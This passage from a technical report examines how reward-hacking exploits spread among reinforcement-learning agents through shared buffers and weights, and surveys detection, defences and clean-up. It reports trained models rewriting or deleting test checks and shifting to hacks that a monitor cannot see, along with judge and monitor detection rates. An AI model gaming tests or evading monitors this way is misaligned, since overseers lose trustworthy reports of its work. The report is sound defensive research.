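The calculation holds only if each run is a separate group with its own source, buffer and random seeds. Suppose the 20 sharing recipients instead used four buffers, with five learners on each. Once one learner on a buffer adopts the exploit, it supplies more exploit data to the other four, so 11 adoptions could come from just three buffers. One remedy is to choose one recipient per buffer in advance and count only those four recipients. If two of them adopt the exploit, the two-sided p-value against the same isolated runs is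 about 0.11.

Small experiments also have little power to detect an effect of sharing. With 1 adoption in 10 isolated runs and 6 in 10 shared runs, the p-value is 0.057, although the difference in rates is slightly larger than before. In Nautiyal's results, three runs with identical settings ended with the planted behaviour on 100%, 40% and 70% of the test prompts. Comparing one shared run with one isolated run could therefore show a difference of 60 points even if sharing had no effect.

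If the arms use the same seeds, the runs form pairs, and McNemar's test is more suitable because it counts only the pairs whose outcomes differ. Irfan and colleagues used it to compare their policies, which they started from the same 40 positions.

### Recognising the exploit

In the toy example, any "loop" action counts as an exploit. Real exploits need a definition, and Hu and colleagues give a strict one for code. Their weak evaluator runs the submitted files inside an ordinary testing framework, which the submitted code can manipulate. Their strict evaluator calls the program's main function directly in a separate process and compares the outputs as text. They count a submission as a hack only if it passes the weak evaluator, fails the strict one and contains one of three known tricks. The last condition excludes legitimate programs that the strict evaluator rejects for unrelated reasons.

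Hu and colleagues checked 400 of the resulting labels by hand and confirmed all of them. This shows that the rule raises few false alarms, but not how many hacks it misses. It misses programs that store the expected test answers, because they also pass the strict evaluator, which uses the same test inputs. A strict evaluator with new inputs would catch many of these programs.

The rule also fails in the exploit-disabled arm, where an attempted exploit earns nothing and so never passes the weak evaluator. The operator therefore has to label attempts separately from successes. In *HACKTRACE*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) released 173,561 annotated coding trajectories and found that training a detector on attempted shortcuts, including failed ones, substantially improved detection.

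Where no rule exists, operators often ask a language model to judge the rollouts. *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis* (Deshpande, Kannappan and Qian, 2026) tested models' ability to do this on 517 coding trajectories, 249 of them honest. *Terminal Wrench* (2026) and *BenchShield* (2026) tested it on other trajectories.

| Benchmark | What the judge saw | Result |
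|---|---|---|
| Deshpande and colleagues | One trajectory at a time | GPT-5.2 scored 45% |
| Deshpande and colleagues | Several trajectories together | GPT-5.2 scored 63% |
| *Terminal Wrench* | The agent's reasoning and actions | GPT-5.4 caught 82% of hacks, with 5% false alarms |
| *Terminal Wrench* | Actions and their results only | GPT-5.4 caught 44% of hacks, with 5% false alarms |
| *BenchShield* | Task, trajectory and reported outcome | The judge caught 35% of hacks, with 62.5% false alarms |

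These results are not directly comparable. Deshpande and colleagues report a macro F1 score, which reflects both missed hacks and false alarms, although they call it a detection rate. They tested models that were current in January 2026. The *BenchShield* result, which is worse than guessing, comes from only 40 trajectories. *BenchShield* attributes this poor performance to missing evidence, since a transcript shows what the agent attempted but not always whether the attempt affected the reward. Its final labels also use the grader's source code, the recorded outcome and the environment's configuration.

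Deshpande and colleagues' models were fairly good at recognising altered tests and code written for particular test cases. They were much worse at recognising leaked information, misuse of tools and superficial changes of style. They also tended to accept a hack if the user in the transcript had accepted it.

The tested models identified hacks better when most of the trajectories in a group were honest. This is a problem for an audit of spread, because most of a recipient's rollouts contain the exploit once it has spread. Saving honest rollouts from early in training would give the judge something to compare with.

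An imperfect judge can still detect full adoption. A judge that catches 44% of hacks and wrongly flags 5% of honest rollouts would flag about 40% of the rollouts from a recipient that exploits 90% of the time, so 50 rollouts would usually be enough to tell that recipient from an honest one. If the recipient exploits only 3% of the time, the judge would flag 6.2% of its rollouts, which is hard to distinguish from the 5% expected for an honest recipient. The judge also cannot date the first exploit, because it would flag an honest recipient about once every 20 rollouts. Testing whether the estimate rose first therefore requires an exact rule or a manual check of the early flags.

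The exploit-removed arm also requires knowing which steps contain the exploit. In HackBench, a benchmark described in *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026), monitors must return the specific commands that carried out a hack. This is closer to what the arm requires than a verdict on the whole rollout.

### Tracing adoption to particular records

An operator who cannot do dozens of training runs may still want to know which records led one recipient to adopt the exploit. Data attribution methods estimate how a trained model would have changed without a given piece of training data. *A Snapshot of Influence* (2025) introduced such a method for PPO. It attributes each checkpoint to the records in the most recent buffer, and scores a record by how closely its gradient matches the gradient of a chosen target, such as the probability of looping.

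For Q-learning with a table, it is possible to identify exactly which experiences a decision depended on. Irfan and colleagues examined 47 decisions in which the trained car acted differently from a policy that was about to fail. For each, they searched for the smallest group of bad experiences that would change the car's choice if the experiences or their penalties were removed. The car switched to the failing policy's action in 46 cases, and changing a single experience was enough in 25 of the 47.

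Replaying a fixed log can hide the fact that an exploit spread. Suppose the source's three "loop" records lead a recipient to start looping. The log then fills with the recipient's own loops, each of which also earns a reward of 5. If the operator deletes only the source's records and replays the rest, the recipient still learns to loop, and the operator may wrongly conclude that the source made no difference. The operator should instead restart from a checkpoint saved before the exposure, remove the source's records and let the recipient gather new experience.

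Rege (2026), in *Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning*, proves that the two procedures can disagree about whether an experience helped or harmed the final policy. The gap between them shrinks quickly when the learning rate is small and every action keeps a reasonable probability. Liu, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *RL-IF*, found that ignoring the effect on later data collection hardly changed their estimates, but they measured this over two rounds of training. A recipient that moves from 1% to 90% looping changes its later data drastically, so a replay is not a safe approximation in that case.

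Estimates of how much a single record influences a neural network are still rough. Liu and colleagues' method follows a record's influence through later updates. On two simulated walking tasks, its scores had a correlation of about 0.2 with the effects measured by retraining, compared with 0.06 and 0.14 for a simpler gradient comparison. In a simulated moon landing, some records that looked harmful in the short term proved beneficial later, and some that looked beneficial proved harmful.

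Nautiyal tested attribution methods on a planted behaviour with a known cause, but gradient size explained most of the methods' apparent success. Ranking training steps by gradient size alone did 4.2 to 4.5 times better than chance, and matched or beat the best attribution method in two of three runs. The planted bonus created the score differences that GRPO needs for a gradient, so large gradients marked the steps where the bonus was active. One successful exploit in a group with seven failures would also produce a large gradient. At the level of single answers, one method's result changed when the same model generated a new set of answers. Attribution scores can suggest which records to remove in a test, but they are not evidence of spread by themselves.

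### Ways the test can mislead

Recipients that start with the source's weights may already be more likely to use the exploit. In one of Nautiyal's runs, earlier supervised training caused the model to keep showing the planted behaviour on about 65% of the prompts after the rewarded answers had been removed. The isolated arm should therefore start from the same weights as the others, and the operator should measure the exploit rate before training. This check is most important for language models that share a pretrained ancestor.

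Shared random seeds can make independent discovery look like spread. Two actors with the same seed may get the same levels and make the same exploratory moves, so both can find the exploit within minutes of each other. The source and the recipient therefore need different seeds, and so do the separate groups within an arm.

A recipient may also adopt a variant of the exploit that the detector misses. Learning a hack on one problem can lead to hacking on others, as in *SimHack*, so the recipient's version may not resemble the source's. Some of these cases would still show up as a widening gap between logged reward and an independent check of the intended outcome, even if the variant had not been labelled.

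An experiment can miss spread by being too short or too long. GPT-5.5, for example, seldom copied Hu and colleagues' hacks until its first attempt had failed and it could revise its code, so a test that ended after one attempt would have missed most of the copying. A very long test hides spread because isolated recipients eventually find the exploit too. If 10% of those still without it find it in each period of training, 88% will have it after 20 periods, and the final counts in the two arms will look much the same. Comparing how long recipients take to adopt the exploit, with those that have not yet adopted it counted as unfinished cases, avoids this problem.

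Ordinary mistakes in running an experiment can also create a false result. One of Nautiyal's runs silently resumed from an earlier attempt and mixed the checkpoints of both. The run passed a simple check that training had occurred, and Nautiyal caught the error only by checking whether each run had started fresh and produced the expected number of rollouts. In a test of spread, the same error could give an "isolated" recipient weights from a run in which the exploit had already appeared.

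## Stopping an exploit from spreading and removing it afterwards

An operator can slow an exploit's spread by limiting what agents share, and screen out some exploits during training. Nobody appears to have tested these defences against an exploit planted in a shared buffer. Most of the evidence comes from single agents or language models that train on their own answers. Once an exploit has spread, fixing the reward code is not enough to remove it, because the buffer still holds the old rewards and the networks have already learned from them.

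### Limiting what agents share

Giving each learner its own buffer stops records of the exploit from passing between learners, but it loses the faster learning that sharing produced in Schmitt and colleagues' nine-agent sweep. Separate buffers don't help in a system like Ape-X, where all actors feed one learner, and population-based training can still spread the exploit by copying weights.

Capping each actor's share of a batch is less disruptive. Under Ape-X's prioritised sampling, one exploiting actor with prediction errors a hundred times larger than usual could supply 4.2% of samples. A cap of 0.5% would cut that by a factor of about eight, but the learner would still draw about 49 exploit samples a second. For a value-based learner, this delays adoption of the exploit but doesn't prevent it. The cap also limits data from an actor that has found a rare genuine success. Once the shared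 network switches to the exploit, the cap has no effect, because every actor then supplies exploit data while staying within its limit. The cap may be more useful as an alarm, since an actor that keeps reaching it is producing data that the network predicts badly, and its rollouts are worth inspecting.

Sharing only between similar policies, as LASER's trust region does, keeps out an exploit that requires a sudden change in behaviour but can admit one that the source learned gradually. This restriction also excludes the unusual experience that makes sharing worthwhile. Saglam and colleagues acknowledge that if only a few of the borrowed transitions in a batch come from a similar policy, weighting the whole batch at once can give those few a weight near zero along with the rest. Their paired agents performed almost equally well with a buffer of 100,000 transitions and one of 1 million. At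 the same rate of play, the smaller buffer would discard an exploit's transitions ten times sooner.

### Robust aggregation and honest reports of a false reward

A standard model of a misbehaving machine in distributed computing is the *Byzantine* agent, which may send anything, including messages designed to do as much damage as possible. Several groups have applied this model to federated reinforcement learning, in which agents keep their trajectories private and send only summaries, such as gradients or value estimates.

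*Fault-Tolerant Federated Reinforcement Learning with Theoretical Guarantee* (Fan, Ma and colleagues, 2021) gives a policy gradient method with a guarantee that holds if fewer than half the agents are faulty. In each round, a server sends its policy to every agent. Each agent runs the policy in its own copy of the environment and returns a gradient, and the server drops gradients that look faulty before averaging the rest. The server must be trustworthy. *Decentralized Federated Policy Gradient with Byzantine Fault-Tolerance and Provably Fast Convergence* (Jordan, Grötschla and colleagues, 2024) removes that requirement by having the agents agree on updates among themselves.

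For Q-learning, Maity and Mitra (2026), in *Learning from Unreliable Trajectories*, also allow any share of faulty agents below one half. The server sends out a table of values, and each agent averages its own targets for every state and action over a long batch of experience. The server then combines the agents' averages with a trimmed mean, which limits the influence of the highest and lowest reports. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the error in the final values is at most about

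1/√(λNT) + ε/√(λT)

where N is the number of agents, T the number of samples per agent, ε the faulty share and λ how often agents visit the rarest state and action. With 100 agents and no faults, the error is a tenth of what one agent would have alone. If 10% are faulty, it roughly doubles, to a fifth. Both terms shrink as the agents collect more data. Maity and Mitra also prove that no method can avoid an error of order ε/√T. *Robust Federated Q-Learning with Almost No Communication* (2026) uses the same kind of attacker, one that knows everything and controls a small fraction of the agents.

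These guarantees do not cover a reward exploit. They promise the best policy for the reward that honest agents observe, and a source actor that reports a payoff of 5 for "loop" is honest in this sense, because the reward code did pay 5. Suppose ten agents report the value of "loop" and the server drops the highest and lowest reports:

| Situation | Reports | Plain average | Trimmed mean |
|---|---|---|---|
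| The reward code pays everyone 5 for looping | ten 5s | 5 | 5 |
| One faulty copy of the environment pays 5, the others 0 | one 5, nine 0s | 0.5 | 0 |
| Looping pays 0, but one machine sends 500 | one 500, nine 0s | 50 | 0 |
| Looping pays everyone 5, but only one agent has tried it | one 5, nine 0s | 0.5 | 0 |

Robust aggregation therefore protects well against a broken machine or a single faulty environment copy, but not against a flaw in the common reward code. The last row applies because an agent with no experience of an action sends 0 in Maity and Mitra's basic algorithm. Trimming would then suppress an exploit, or a genuine breakthrough, until more agents had tried it. Their theorem rules out this case by requiring enough data for every agent to visit every state and action. A second version of the algorithm counts only agents that can reach a given state and action, and requires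 fewer than half of those agents to be faulty. If the source were the only such agent, its report would count in full.

The same method could also obstruct a repair. If an operator fixes the reward code on three machines out of ten, those three report 0 for "loop" and the other seven report 5. A server that drops the three lowest and three highest reports is left with four 5s. Repairing all the machines at once would avoid this.

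### Screening transitions before they enter the buffer

Another defence is to predict what a transition would teach the agent before storing it. Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026), in *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*, built such a screen, called MCVL, for value-based learners. When a new transition arrives, MCVL goes through four steps:

1. It makes two copies of the agent's network, and trains one on the buffer alone and the other on the buffer plus the new transition.
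2. It lets both copies play, either in the environment or in a model of it.
3. It scores their play with the agent's current reward model and value estimates, which stay frozen during the comparison.
4. It stores the transition only if the copy that trained on it scores at least as well as the other.

Suppose the reward model predicts a reward of 1 for "finish" and 0 for "loop". The copy that trains on a "loop" record starts looping and scores 0. The other copy finishes and scores 1, so MCVL discards the record. If the scores are always within ε of the intended return, MCVL rejects every transition that would lower the intended return by more than 2ε.

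The reward model has to start from data without exploits. Opryshko and colleagues collected these data either in a safe version of the environment or from random play that was unlikely to find the exploit. In one gridworld, 300 training steps in the safe version were enough for every run to avoid hacking. Without any steps in the safe version, MCVL did no better than ordinary Q-learning.

The tests of MCVL covered four gridworlds and three simulated robot tasks, with ten runs of each. In one task, a robot arm earns a bonus of 50 for staying in a small region for 15 steps, as if it were holding down a hidden button. The ordinary learner consistently found the bonus once a target happened to lie in that region. MCVL filtered out the transitions that earned the bonus, and in all seven tasks it ended up performing about as well as an agent trained on the intended reward.

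Several simpler rules did worse in the gridworld tests. Comparing the policy before and after a single update did not reliably prevent hacking, because one update barely changes behaviour. Discarding every transition with a surprising reward also removed useful ones. Replacing the rewards of rejected transitions with a large penalty worked less well than discarding them. The penalised transitions built up in the buffer and made the test copies less likely to learn the exploit, so the comparison no longer revealed it.

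MCVL fails when the reward model already gives the exploit a high score. Opryshko and colleagues give the example of a boat-racing game in which the agent repeatedly collects boosts instead of following the track. If the reward model has learned to reward boosts, it scores this behaviour highly. Detection also became less reliable when the full environment differed from the safe one, even if the difference was only visual.

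All these tests used single agents, and MCVL could be too slow for a large shared system. On the robot tasks, it took 1.8 to 4.2 times as long as ordinary training, even though it checked only transitions whose reward differed noticeably from the prediction. With the gridworld settings, one check takes 10,000 network updates and 1,200 steps of play. At Ape-X's 19 updates a second, the updates alone would take almost nine minutes, over three times as long as a transition stays in the buffer.

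Sharing would also make a missed exploit more harmful. The reward model trains on the buffer, so once a few "loop" records get in, it starts to predict their reward. "Loop" records from other actors then have rewards close to the predicted ones, so MCVL admits them without a check.

A less demanding option is to train the reward model on clean data, freeze it and use its predictions in place of logged rewards. An agent trained this way matched one trained on the intended reward in five of the seven tasks, which suggests that much of the protection in those tasks came from the clean reward model. The method failed badly in a task where the reward model was wrong. In one run of another task, the policy learned to exploit the model's errors, and its true performance collapsed while its predicted reward rose far above anything achievable. Many actors exploring at once would probably find such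 errors sooner.

### Discounting answers that look like shortcuts

For language models, Wu and Tang (2026), in *From Rebound to Remedy*, reduce the reward of suspected hacks before GRPO computes its advantages. They look for signs of a hack in the model's internal activations. They wrote 80 pairs of sentences that differ mainly in whether the speaker takes an illegitimate shortcut, and used 60 of them to find the direction in which the activations differ. An answer's shortcut score is its position along that direction. Their method, advantage modification, standardises the scores within each group of answers, giving each answer a score z, and replaces the reward r of any answer with an above-average score by

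r · (1 − α/(1 + e^(−z)))

In the main experiments α is 2.

Two small models were trained on programming problems and allowed to rewrite the tests. The hack rates below were measured on new problems where the models could still rewrite the tests, and the solve rates on problems where they could not.

| Training method | Phi-4-mini hacks | Phi-4-mini solves | Llama-3.2-3B hacks | Llama-3.2-3B solves |
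|---|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 99.9% | 1.2% | 78.9% | 1.9% |
| Suppressing the shortcut direction while the model writes | 72.3% | 6.1% | 53.4% | 3.0% |
| Penalty from a language-model judge | 31.6% | 8.1% | 23.6% | 4.3% |
| Advantage modification | 24.9% | 12.0% | 15.1% | 5.1% |

Advantage modification worked best, but it still left a hack rate of 15–25%. It also lowered hacking from 79.0% to 18.1% in Qwen3-4B and from 75.2% to 16.0% in Qwen3-8B. Each model trained only on its own answers.

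With α = 2, the formula removes all the reward from an answer whose shortcut score is just above its group's average, and a higher score makes the reward negative. This could reverse the update for one borrowed exploit among seven failures. If only the exploit has a high shortcut score, its z is 2.65, its reward falls from 1 to −0.87, and its advantage changes from +2.65 to −2.65. The same would happen to a lone honest success with a slightly above-average score, so a false alarm on a hard problem would teach the model to avoid the right answer.

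An operator should also check which activations the code uses. Wu and Tang describe taking them at the end of the prompt, but all the answers in a GRPO group share a prompt, so they would all get the same score.

Their training runs also suggest that using easier problems might prevent hacking without a detector. The models first tried to rewrite the tests and failed, then attempted honest solutions, and returned to hacking when honest attempts earned too little. On easier problems, Phi-4-mini kept solving honestly, but Llama-3.2-3B still returned to hacking. In a swarm, an agent that received a working exploit from another agent would skip the failed attempts, so easier problems might have less time to help.

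### What filters and penalties leave behind

The simplest response to a detected hack is to delete its records or give them a low reward. For a Q-learner, deletion mostly delays learning the hack. If a filter removes 90% of "loop" records, the remaining 10% still have a reward of 5, and the learner needs only a few of them. Penalties can be more effective because they lower the average reward. If the system changes the reward of detected "loop" records to 0, the average for "loop" falls below the reward of 1 for "finish" once the detector catches more than 80% of them. If it changes the reward to −5, catching just over 40% is enough.

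That calculation assumes that the detector misses hacks at random, but most detectors miss particular kinds of hacks, and training then favours those kinds. Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, demonstrated this on Khalifa and colleagues' number puzzles. Their monitor recognised only one hack, replacing the test with one that always passes. With a penalty for that hack, Qwen3-8B stopped using it but learned to delete the part of the test that checks whether each number appears exactly once. It did so in about 26% of its answers, and the monitor would have reported no hacks.

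In one toy task, a small model answers questions such as what colour a banana is, and earns a little extra reward for adding "actually", "exactly", "quite" or "indeed". The monitor detects every word except "indeed", and when the other three are penalised, the model adds "indeed" every time. Across six such tasks, both penalties and filtering nearly eliminated the detectable hacks but left high rates of undetectable ones.

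Ward and colleagues propose GRAFT, a method that controls where in the network learning takes place and leaves the reward unchanged. It adds two small sets of neurons, called the "forget" and "retain" adapters, to a frozen model. Answers that the monitor flags update only the forget adapter, and all other answers update both. Some extra training with only the retain adapter switched on, usually in a separate environment without exploits, helps the model work without the forget adapter. The operator removes the forget adapter after training.

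With GRAFT, Qwen3-8B hacked on 1.6% of answers after the forget adapter was removed, compared with 4.7% before reinforcement learning and about 22% when both adapters learned from everything. In a version where hacking was impossible, it also solved about 16 percentage points more puzzles than before reinforcement learning. The monitor never detected the other types of hack, but the model did not learn them, perhaps because the detectable hack already earned full reward.

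This experiment involved shared data only before reinforcement learning, when Ward and colleagues trained the model on Khalifa and colleagues' set of o4-mini answers, which included a few hacks. GRAFT therefore stopped reinforcement learning from amplifying hacking that had come partly from another model. During reinforcement learning, the model trained only on its own answers.

A second experiment trained Qwen3-32B to imitate other models' programming trajectories, half of which contained hacks. The monitor labelled only a fifth of the hacks. When prompted to cheat, the model trained with GRAFT never did, while the untrained model and one trained on perfectly filtered data each cheated on about 30% of tasks. Without that prompt, the benefit was less clear, because with most methods the model hacked on fewer than about 5% of tasks. The rate was higher for two methods, including removing only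 the labelled hacks. Each method had a single training run.

In the toy tasks, models trained with GRAFT often learned the intended task less well than models trained with a reward penalty. GRAFT fails if the model starts producing only hacks, because no honest behaviour is left to reinforce. In one toy task, swapping the detectable and undetectable words left the final model hacking about 60% of the time.

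Under GRAFT, the model writes its training answers with both adapters on, and in the puzzle experiment up to 38% of those answers contained the detectable hack. If a node in a swarm broadcast these answers, it would expose every other node to the exploit, and only nodes that also used GRAFT could remove what they learned from it.

### How long old rewards survive a repair

Repairing the reward function changes only the rewards of new transitions, so the learner keeps drawing stored "loop" records with a reward of 5 until they leave the buffer. The example below compares Ape-X's buffer with a hypothetical one that a few physical robots fill at 10 transitions a second. In the example, both buffers discard their oldest transitions first, both learners sample uniformly, and 5% of the records in each buffer are "loop" records from before the repair. The robots' learner draws 2,560 transitions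 a second.

| | Fast turnover | Slow turnover |
|---|---|---|
| Capacity | 2 million | 1 million |
| New transitions per second | 12,500 | 10 |
| Last old reward leaves after | 160 seconds | 28 hours |
| Average stored reward for "loop" falls below 1 after | 128 seconds | 22 hours |
| False rewards drawn after the repair | 39,000 | 6.4 million |

The fourth row assumes that the actors keep looping at the same rate and record the correct reward of 0. The old records then dominate the average for 80% of the turnover time. If the actors stop looping, they add no corrected records, and the average recorded reward for looping stays at 5 until the last old record is gone. Cleaning the buffer is better than waiting, because even in the fast buffer the learner draws tens of thousands of false rewards after the repair. Some stores, such as Pohlen and colleagues' demonstration buffer, keep their contents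 throughout training, so waiting never clears them.

### Relabelling stored rewards

The operator can also recompute every stored reward with the repaired function. This resembles an idea from research on reward tampering, in which an agent interferes with the process that produces its reward. According to Opryshko and colleagues, Everitt and colleagues (2021) showed when an agent that optimises its current reward function has no incentive to tamper. Such an agent judges outcomes by the function it has now, so it gains nothing from altering that function to give higher rewards later.

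Relabelling applies the same principle to stored data by replacing each logged reward with one computed from the stored state, action and next state. If an agent earned its reward by changing the reward code, an untouched copy of the original function is enough to correct the record. If the original function was wrong, as in the finish/loop example, the operator must repair it first, because the old function would return 5 again.

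The record also has to contain everything the corrected reward function needs. Language-model answers are easy to relabel, because the operator can run a repaired checker on the stored text. An Atari record holds screen images, which may not show the part of the game's memory that determines the correct reward. If a buffer stores only three-step reward sums, the operator also needs the individual rewards to relabel it. The operator should delete any records that can't be relabeled.

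Relabelling can correct a Q-learner's estimate without the agent repeating the exploit, which deletion cannot do. If the estimate for "loop" is 5 and the step size is 0.1, 16 relabelled samples bring it below 1. Deletion leaves the estimate at 5, so the agent has to loop another 16 times to learn that looping no longer earns reward. After deletion, a learner that never acts would keep the false estimate indefinitely. The system should also recompute priorities after relabelling, because a corrected record now has a large prediction error and prioritised replay would otherwise be slow to draw it.

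Relabelling exploits as failures is much less effective under GRPO. A group with one exploit and seven failures becomes eight failures, which produces no update. Relabelling therefore stops these records from reinforcing the exploit but does not undo what the model has already learned, so the operator has to restore earlier weights.

### The clean-up sequence

The order of the steps matters, because clean weights that train on an uncleaned buffer start learning the exploit again at once. No published study appears to have tested a full clean-up of this kind. The sequence below follows from how these systems work:

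1. Pause the learners, the actors and any copying of weights. Save the buffer, the logs and the current weights for later tests.
2. Repair the reward code, run the recorded exploits through it to confirm that they no longer pay, and install it on every actor.
3. Relabel or delete the affected records in every store, including demonstrations, pools of successful episodes and batches still waiting on the actors.
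4. Restore each affected learner to weights from before its first exposure.
5. Find every network, dataset and model that descends from the affected ones.
6. Refill the buffer with new experience and resume training.
7. Test again for the exploit and its variants.

The checkpoint in step 4 must predate the first time the learner sampled the exploit, not just the first time it used the exploit. After two "loop" samples, the Q-learner in the toy example still prefers "finish", but one more false reward would make it prefer "loop". The log of sampled keys shows when the learner was first exposed. The operator should restore the target network and the optimiser's running averages from the same checkpoint. In Ape-X, a target network left unrestored could keep feeding the exploit's old value into the estimates for earlier moves for up to 132 seconds.

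Restoring weights from a checkpoint discards all the legitimate learning since then, so a team might prefer to keep the current network and train the exploit out with corrected rewards. This is reasonable when the exploit is a single easy action such as "loop", but riskier for language models. Khalifa and colleagues found that hacking learned on puzzles carried over to other programming problems, so correcting the rewards on the original task might not stop the hacking on other tasks.

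In population-based training, the record of copies shows which members descend from the source. After three rounds of truncation selection, about eight of 20 members would have the exploit, and the operator could replace them with copies of the other 12. After six rounds there may be no clean member left, in which case the operator has to restore the whole population from an earlier checkpoint. The operator must also clear the stored fitness scores, which come from recent episodes. If they still include the old rewards, the next round would copy any exploiting member that the search missed. The exploit is harder to remove once it has spread outside the run. A swarm node cannot withdraw answers it has already broadcast, and another team may have used them to train a different model.

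Whether to keep the honest part of the buffer depends on when the operator noticed the exploit. If only the source was exploiting, the other records are still useful and the learner can resume almost immediately. If the shared network had already switched, nearly all recent records come from the exploiting policy. Even with correct rewards, they cover few of the situations that an honest policy would reach, so it is better to empty the buffer. Refilling it takes under three minutes at Ape-X's rate and more than a day at the robots' rate.

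The retest should put each restored policy in a state where the exploit is possible and count how often the policy attempts it. If it makes no attempt in 300 trials, its true rate is probably below 1%, with 95% confidence. The operator also needs to check the intended outcome without relying on the detector used during training. The monitor in Ward and colleagues' experiment would have passed the penalised model, which was still hacking on about a quarter of its answers.
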